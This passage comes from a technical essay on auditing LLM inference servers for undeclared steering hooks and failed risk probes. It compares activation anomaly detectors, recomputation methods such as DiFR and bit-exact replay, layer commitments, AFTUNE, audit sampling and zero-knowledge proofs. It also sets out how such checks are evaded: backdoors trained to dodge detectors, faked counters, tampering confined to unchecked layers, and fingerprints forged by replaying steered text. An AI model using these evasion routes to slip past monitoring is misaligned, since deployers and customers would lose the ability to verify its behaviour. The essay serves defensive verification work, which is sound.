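The consistency check's tolerance can't be zero, because GPU arithmetic depends slightly on which requests share a batch. Zhang and colleagues submitted the same prompts twice to a busy server. With the default kernels, their probe policies reached different decisions in 0.8% to 6.3% of pairs. In vLLM's batch-invariant mode, which removes this dependence but slows the server, all 5,964 pairs matched. Those policies also read generated text, which can diverge after one different token, so a probe that reads only the prompt should vary less.

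Each test prompt covers only one path through the engine, and an attacker might recognise it as a test. The bank would therefore need realistic prompts, both short and long and some with a cached beginning, sent to every copy of the model at quiet and busy times.

### Detectors of abnormal activations

Some detectors learn what normal activations look like and flag unusual ones. Min, Pham and Sun (2026), in *Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models*, compare each layer's output with the previous layer's, at the last token of the prompt:

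$$\delta_\ell = h_\ell - h_{\ell-1}$$

The method first runs 200 clean examples to find the mean and spread of every number in $\delta_\ell$, the difference at layer $\ell$. For a new prompt, it measures how far each layer's difference is from its mean, in units of that spread. It then combines these distances into one score, allowing for the tendency of neighbouring layers to deviate together. If the score exceeds a threshold, the system refuses to answer.

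This is the same difference the block check uses, but here the comparison is with past behaviour instead of the block's own attention and MLP outputs. The comparison could therefore detect a change inside a block, but it could also flag prompts that are unusual but harmless.

Min and colleagues tested the method on backdoors (hidden behaviours trained into a model), jailbreaks and prompt injections, but not on undeclared hooks. On Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma 2, less than 1% of backdoor attacks got through on average, and the method slowed the model by less than 0.1%. But it also flagged 12.5% to 15.7% of clean inputs. At that rate, a bank's customer-service assistant that received 10,000 harmless requests a day would refuse well over 1,000 of them, which is too many for practical use.

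The method also did worse against an attacker who trained the backdoor to avoid it. At the strongest setting, the three attacks succeeded 76.5%, 16.5% and 4.0% of the time. A hook's author could presumably optimise a vector the same way.

For hooks, watching the share of flagged requests may be more useful than refusing each flagged request. An undeclared vector that acts on every request shifts $\delta_\ell$ every time, so a jump in that share from 14% to 60% would justify an investigation. The deployer would have to collect the clean examples while only the declared hooks were running, because otherwise the undeclared vector's effect would be included in the baseline. A hook that acts only after the first generated token would go undetected, because the method examines nothing later than the prompt.

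Yan and colleagues propose scrubbing, a defence that changes the activations instead of refusing the request. They describe it as suppressing abnormal interventions and "orthogonalizing" the path of the activations between layers, which presumably means removing the part that points in a suspicious direction. They report that scrubbing reduced the success of their malicious steering plug-in by 80% in the configuration they tested.

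That figure is hard to use because the paper gives no algorithm for scrubbing, no false-alarm rate and no test against an attacker who knows about the scrubbing. It also doesn't identify which configuration the figure is for. If the figure is for the headline attack, scrubbing cut brand mentions from 97.8% of answers to about 20%, which is below the 26.7% measured without any plug-in.

Scrubbing is also a write hook. It could remove the bank's own steering vector, which is an intervention too, and a scrubbing error would change customers' answers. A bank that used scrubbing would have to declare it, run it in a fixed order relative to the steering hook, and retrain the risk probe on scrubbed activations.

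### The objection that the instrument is itself a hook

Counters and capture points are code attached to the forward pass, so they need checking as much as the hooks do. The signed manifest should list them with their own hashes and locations. They can also change the output, as the capture points on attention queries and keys did.

For accidental failures, the objection isn't very damaging, because a counter can fail safely. If the bank's probe fails to run, fraudulent requests go through unnoticed, but if its counter fails to run, the count is too low and the server refuses the request. Because the expected count comes from the scheduler, a single fault is also unlikely to make both numbers wrong by the same amount.

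An attacker with code in the serving process can still write the expected step number into the buffer without capturing anything, or give the block check four vectors that add up. Zhang and colleagues leave this attacker out of scope, but suggest that later versions could run the release gate and keep its records in trusted hardware. This would protect the records from the host's administrator, but it would protect them from a malicious plug-in only if the plug-in ran outside the protected area and couldn't write to the GPU memory that holds the counters.

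Deployers can test an instrument by breaking a hook on purpose, as Zhang and colleagues did when they removed their capture. On a server that handles no customer traffic, the bank could switch off its steering hook, halve the hook's strength and add a vector at block 9 in separate tests, and see which alarms go off each time. It should repeat the tests after every engine upgrade, since an upgrade can disable the instrument along with the hook.

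## Recomputing requests on a trusted copy

Counters and block checks run on the same server they check, so someone with code in the serving process can falsify their results. Recomputation moves the check to another machine, where the verifier runs some past requests through a trusted copy of the declared system and compares the results with what the server produced.

For the bank, the procedure could be:

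1. The server saves each prompt and answer with the sampling settings, the hook settings and the probe's score. It may also save an activation fingerprint.
2. It immediately sends the verifier a hash of the record, so that nobody can change the record later without the verifier noticing.
3. The verifier picks requests at random and runs them on the trusted copy, with the steering hook and the risk probe in place.
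4. The verifier compares the tokens, the fingerprints and the probe's scores.

The trusted copy can read the saved prompt and answer together in one forward pass instead of generating the answer again, because each token attends only to itself and the tokens before it. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) puts the gain in throughput at three to five times. However, the last row of activations in the combined pass belongs to the end of the answer, so a probe that takes the last row would score the wrong token. The trusted copy has to give the probe the position where the prompt ended.

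### Why two honest runs differ

Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it starts with 1,000 and adds 4 twice, the total stays at 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down each time. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8, and adding 1,000 gives 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010.

A GPU splits long sums into parts. The split depends on the kernel, which the engine chooses based on the hardware, the software version and the number of requests in the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different activations on a busy server and a quiet one. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, the difference can change which one is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ too. Karvonen and colleagues cite a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model answered one prompt 1,000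 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and gave 80 different answers.

A verifier who only compared texts would therefore frequently accuse honest servers. To avoid this, the verifier can either measure whether a difference is larger than rounding would explain or reproduce the rounding exactly.

### DiFR: comparing tokens under a shared seed

DiFR takes the first approach. Karvonen and colleagues motivate it with two faults in public services. By their account, Anthropic disclosed in 2025 that a bug had kept its service from picking the most likely tokens and had gone unnoticed for weeks. The model put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts and made obvious syntax errors in code. Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models, compared providers of Kimi K2 and found that tool calls from some of them were only 61% to 72% similar to those from a reference version.

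The method relies on how engines such as vLLM pick a token. The engine adds a random number to each token's score and takes the highest total:

$$z_i = \ell_i + T \cdot g_i$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $T$ is the temperature, which controls how random the choice is, and $g_i$ is the random number. A seed determines all the random numbers, so if the server and the verifier use the same seed, they add the same numbers and can choose different tokens only if the model's scores differ.

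Let $t^*$ be the token that the server sent and $\hat t$ the verifier's own choice. The token's DiFR score is

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

$\delta$ is zero when the verifier and the server choose the same token. Suppose the verifier's totals are 2.4 for "yes" and 2.3 for "no", and the server sent "no". Then $\delta = 0.1$, which rounding could explain. If the total for "no" were 0.4, $\delta$ would be 2.0, which is much more suspicious. Karvonen and colleagues cap very large values so a few outlier tokens don't dominate the average.

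With a shared seed, more than 98% of tokens from an honest server exactly match the verifier's recomputed tokens, but a server with a small fault often matches on over 95%. A single token is therefore weak evidence, and the verifier has to average over many.

### Activation fingerprints

Activations reveal a fault sooner, because they change even when the chosen token doesn't. Saving all of them would take thousands of numbers per token, so DiFR's second method compresses them:

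$$f = Pa$$

The vector $a$ holds the $D$ numbers of an activation. A random matrix $P$, built from a shared seed, reduces them to $k$ numbers. The server saves the result, $f$. The verifier computes its own version, $\hat f$, and measures the distance $\lVert f - \hat f \rVert$.

If a hook shifts an activation by $\Delta$, the fingerprint shifts by $P\Delta$, which is typically $\sqrt{k/D}$ times as long as $\Delta$. With $D = 4{,}096$ and $k = 8$, that is about 4%. Rounding errors shrink by the same factor, so the shift is about as large relative to them as it was in the full activation, but a single comparison is less reliable with only eight numbers.

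Karvonen and colleagues tested three models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Their headline results concern weights cut from 16 to 4 bits per number, a way of serving a model more cheaply. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three, the AUC was 0.9993 with 300 output tokens and 0.9997 with the fingerprints of just 2 tokens. A verifier who can't afford many false alarms should look at a stricter version of the AUC, which counts only thresholds with at most 1% of them. Again, 0.5 is guessing:

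| Fault on Qwen3-30B-A3B | Tokens only, 300 | Tokens only, 10,000 | Fingerprints, 2 | Fingerprints, 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.977 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 1.000 |
| 8-bit cache of keys and values | 0.587 | 1.000 | 0.571 | 0.998 |
| Temperature 1.1 where 1.0 was declared | 0.498 | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.507 |
| Wrong seed | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.507 | 0.506 |

The fingerprints miss the last two faults because those faults change how the engine picks tokens, not the forward pass. The token score misses the temperature change because the honest runs used different types of GPU and so varied a lot among themselves. When server and verifier used the same hardware and software, a few thousand tokens were enough to detect it. A weak steering vector may well be as hard to detect as that temperature change, so a verifier looking for hooks should match the server's set-up closely.

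The researchers also tried the token method on five companies that offered Llama 3.1 8B to the public in November 2025. They set the temperature to zero, so they didn't need a seed. Groq's service came close to the 16-bit reference, and SiliconFlow's behaved like the 8-bit version it advertised. The other three differed more, and two of those used an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the gap. A high score therefore shows that the service differs from the verifier's specification, but not which part is different. A company could also easily cheat this kind of spot check by serving the right system only at temperature zero.

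### Reproducing every bit

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, takes the second way. The experiments used unmodified vLLM and the Hugging Face library, without the settings that force reproducible results at the cost of speed. Repeated runs agreed to the last bit as long as these conditions matched:

- the GPU model
- the exact weights, in the number format that the server uses
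- the way the model is split across GPUs
- the software versions, including any custom kernels
- the number of requests in the batch at each forward pass

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment, and recording it takes one integer per pass. If a pass mixes requests whose prompts are still being processed with requests that are already generating, the server must also record each request's status and length. The content of the other requests never made a difference in Cankaya's experiments, so the verifier wouldn't need to see other customers' text. Karvonen and colleagues warn that this content can matter in mixture-of-experts models, where tokens may compete for places in the sub-networks.

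The only real randomness left came from some kernels that unpack weights stored as small integers. These kernels use `atomicAdd`, which lets many GPU threads add to the same number in whatever order they arrive, and that order changes from run to run. For one Qwen model, switching to a different kernel for the same weights removed the randomness. Kimi K2 Thinking, the model that Goodfire steered, was also affected, so a deployer who wants bit-exact audits should check the kernels before choosing a number format.

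Cankaya also wrote an emulator that predicts a GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU. For Qwen3-4B, it reproduced all 71 million values captured in an attention block with 4,000 tokens. It matched MLP blocks on four GPU models and, on an A100 GPU, the whole 36-block network for inputs of 32 and 250 tokens. Its one failure was on an H100 with 100 tokens, where NVIDIA's library used a proprietary kernel and 37.9% of the values in one step of the MLP differed. The result was the same in the H100's confidential mode, which suggests that a deployer can combine attestation with recomputation. The emulator does not yet cover mixture-of-experts models or other companies' chips.

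Requiring exact agreement removes the need for a tolerance but makes the replay slower. Reading a prompt and generating an answer can use different kernels, so the verifier has to feed in the saved answer token by token, in batches of the original size. Without the same GPU model or an emulator, the verifier has to judge whether differences are too large to be hardware noise. When Cankaya replayed runs on a different generation of GPU, changing the attention software produced differences 5 to 10 times the hardware noise, but the effect of changing the batch size could not be distinguished from that noise.

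### Putting the hooks into the specification

DiFR's verifier checks the server against a specification that covers the weights, number format, sampling settings and seed. Karvonen and colleagues don't mention hooks. If the bank's trusted copy lacked the steering hook, every correctly computed answer would look altered, so the specification must include the full hook manifest and any hook settings that came with the request. For text served from the cache, it must also include the hook settings from the pass that produced the stored keys and values.

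With the right specification, the replay should reveal a fault in a write hook. If the steering hook fails on the server, the activations change from block 14 onward, so a fingerprint taken after the last block should differ from the verifier's. A fingerprint taken before block 14 would still match, because the replay uses the same tokens. The bank could save fingerprints at several depths, and the first mismatch would show roughly where the fault lies. Comparing fingerprints would also reveal an undeclared vector at block 9, or a strength of 2 where the manifest says 4.

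Bit-exact replay should detect even a tiny vector if rounding doesn't erase it. But it requires the trusted copy to run the hook exactly as the server does. A compiler that merges the steering addition with a neighbouring step may round differently from one that keeps them separate.

Recomputation can miss a hook that fails the same way on both systems, a weakness neither study discusses. If the bank's startup script registers a hook too late for the compiled graph, and the verifier builds the trusted copy with the same script and engine, both systems omit the hook and their results match exactly. Bit-exact replay makes this problem worse because it requires identical software. The verifier should first deliberately break the trusted copy's hooks and confirm that its results change. Occasionally replaying a request in eager mode, where hooks run reliably, would also help, though the comparison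 would then need a tolerance again.

### The gap for read hooks

If the bank's risk probe doesn't run, the answer and the fingerprints still match. Cankaya says that recomputation detects "numerically relevant" changes, and a missing probe usually isn't one. (Bit-exact replay might notice a missing probe on attention queries or keys, where Yu and colleagues found that capturing values can alter the output.)

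The trusted copy computes its own probe score. If that score is high enough to stop a request, say 0.94, but the bank answered the request, then the probe or the code that acts on it must have failed. This check can detect a failure only on requests that the probe should have stopped. If those are one in 2,000 and the bank audits 100 out of 10,000 requests, the chance that the audit includes any of them is about 5%.

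If the server is supposed to log the probe's score with every request, auditing a single request reveals a probe that never runs, because the score is missing from the log. If the log and the trusted copy both show a score of 0.31, that is good evidence that the right probe read the right activations.

A correct score could still have arrived too late, or the application could have ignored it. The log therefore has to include the decision to answer or stop, and its hash has to reach the verifier before the answer reaches the customer. The sample must also include stopped requests, or the verifier would not detect a lowered threshold. When a score falls within rounding error of 0.9, the two systems can reach different decisions even without tampering, so the verifier shouldn't treat that as a failure.

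### Have these methods been tested on steering hooks?

DiFR's tests cover number formats, temperature, seeds and sampling bugs, and Cankaya varied hardware and software. Neither tested a steering vector. The two experiments closest to such a test come from systems that check parts of the network instead of replaying all of it.

In *TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026), the server publishes a short cryptographic tag, called a commitment, that fixes its activations before the verifier chooses which ones to check. The verifier then picks some layers and a few values in each. The server reveals those values with their inputs, and the verifier recomputes them from the model's weights. On a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, where inference took about 10 seconds, the check added 98.6 milliseconds for the server and 12 for the verifier, which needed no GPU.

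The attack models are weight noise, prompt tampering and shortcuts that save money on computation. The researchers justify the noise partly as a model of "adversarial hooks in intermediate layers", but the attack they define changes the weights. They say an attacker could also add noise to activations, which would amount to an undeclared write hook with a random vector, but they report no separate figure for this in their main results. The method detected 99% of attacks that skipped layers, 92% of those that replaced layers with approximations that need less computation, and 90% of those that used 4-bit arithmetic.

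The method still looks promising for hooks. It resembles the check that a block's output equals its input plus its update, but the verifier also recomputes the update, so the method covers changes inside the attention part or the MLP as well.

The choice of layers matters more. Baser and colleagues rank layers by a property of their weights that indicates how strongly each layer affects the output. When the attacker knew the ranking and altered only unchecked layers, the verifier missed every attack. Only 3.98% of those attacks changed the output, but that low rate is not reassuring for steering hooks, because someone who installs one picks a layer where it works. Mixing in randomly chosen layers gives every layer some chance of being checked.

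*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to testing a write hook. Its system, AFTUNE, divides the network into groups of layers and saves the activations at the boundaries. For an audit, trusted hardware recomputes one group from its saved input and compares the result with the saved output. With groups of four layers, AFTUNE slowed Llama 3.1 8B by 4%, and each check took 12.5 seconds.

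The researchers then simulated a provider who adds small, specially computed changes to the activations at every boundary to change the model's prediction. In 16-bit arithmetic, many of these changes were no larger than the differences between honest runs, so any threshold that caught them would also flag many honest runs. In 32-bit arithmetic, honest differences were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the changes stood out. Jin and colleagues therefore recommend at least 32-bit arithmetic for checking inference, but production servers commonly use 16 bits or fewer.

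They also argue that the attack would be difficult because the provider has to solve an optimisation problem for each request while the customer waits. A steering vector avoids that problem because its author computes it once. But a fixed vector isn't tailored to the request and probably has to be larger to have an effect. These results don't show whether a useful steering vector fits inside the 16-bit tolerance, though it would be fairly easy to test.

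### How many requests to audit

Suppose the bank audits each request with a probability of 1%, and an undeclared hook affected 300 requests. If every check is perfect, the chance of missing all 300 is

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.049,$$

or about 5%. The total number of requests doesn't matter. This is the same calculation as for behavioural tests that miss a rare hook, but an audit draws on real traffic, so the verifier doesn't have to guess what triggers the hook. The server also can't behave well only for tests, as long as the verifier chooses after the server has sent its hashes.

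If each check detects an affected request only half the time, the chance of missing all 300 rises to 22%. Even with perfect checks, a 1% audit would have a 74% chance of missing a hook that affected only 30 requests. The bank would have to audit about 9.5% of its traffic to reduce that chance to 5%.

DiFR's token score works poorly for this kind of audit when answers are short, because it needs hundreds or thousands of tokens. The verifier then has to pool many answers, and a hook that acts on one answer in 100 moves the average by only a hundredth of its effect. Karvonen and colleagues simulated a similarly rare bug that, for 1% of tokens, chose at random between the two most likely ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, averaging the scores did not detect the bug, but keeping only the most extreme scores detected it reliably with 10,000 tokens. Fingerprints work better for judging single requests.

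Token scores and fingerprints also raise some false alarms, and someone has to investigate each one. Bit-exact comparison largely avoids them because untampered runs match the trusted copy exactly.

Replaying a sample of requests takes a modest amount of computing power. Cankaya estimates that for 3,200 requests a day, each with 6,000 tokens, on a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, the raw arithmetic would occupy about three large server CPUs. The emulator's overhead would multiply that by at least ten. If 0.1% of the records were false, a sample of 3,200 would have a 96% chance of including at least one of them.

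### What a matching fingerprint leaves open

A fingerprint shows that the declared system produces these activations when given this text, but not that it wrote the text. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) calls such methods "proofs of reconstructability rather than generation authenticity". A dishonest server could generate the answer with an undeclared vector, run the finished text through the declared system, and save the fingerprints from that second run.

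Karvonen and colleagues point out that this doesn't help a provider who wants to save money, since it still has to run the right model. But someone who steers a model to promote a brand may be willing to pay for a second run. The token score closes much of this gap, because with a fixed seed the clean system would have chosen different tokens. The customer or the verifier should choose the seed, because a server that picked its own could try many seeds until one fit the steered text.

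### Trust and privacy

The verifier needs the weights, the vectors and the probe, so outsiders can use recomputation only for open models with published hooks. For a closed model, the deployer can audit its own servers or those it rents, but a customer has to trust whoever runs the copy. Trusted hardware can run the copy instead, as in AFTUNE, subject to the limits of attestation.

Saving requests puts customers' privacy at risk. The bank would have to keep their messages for as long as the verifier might ask for them, and someone who broke into the archive would get all of them. The bank could reduce this risk by choosing each day's sample that evening and deleting the rest. DiFR's fingerprints take up little space. In its most favourable tests, less than half a byte per token was enough to detect an 8-bit cache. AFTUNE's boundary activations for the Llama model take 0.84 megabytes per request,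 or 840 gigabytes for a million requests.

An audit also comes after the fact. The bank can learn from it on Tuesday that the probe was missing on Monday, but by then the fraudulent requests have gone through.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic proof that lets anyone check a computation's result without repeating the computation or seeing its secret parts. The bank could use one to prove that an answer came from a particular model with particular hooks, and the customer could check the proof without the weights or a trusted verifier.

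Cryptographic proofs of a model's computation are still far too slow for a chatbot, although Cankaya notes that they have become much faster. Karvonen and colleagues cite a 2025 system that needs about 2,646 seconds per token for a 7-billion-parameter Llama model. An earlier system, zkLLM from 2024, takes 803 seconds to prove a single forward pass of a 13-billion-parameter model, after 986 seconds of preparation. At 803 seconds per token, a 500-token answer would take more than four and a half days to prove. Checking a zkLLM proof takes about four seconds, according to Baser and colleagues, so the server does almost all of the work.

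Hooks would add almost no computation, because they need far less arithmetic than a forward pass. A proof could also close part of the gap for read hooks by showing that the probe's score was computed from the activations that produced the answer, but it would not show that the bank's application stopped the request.
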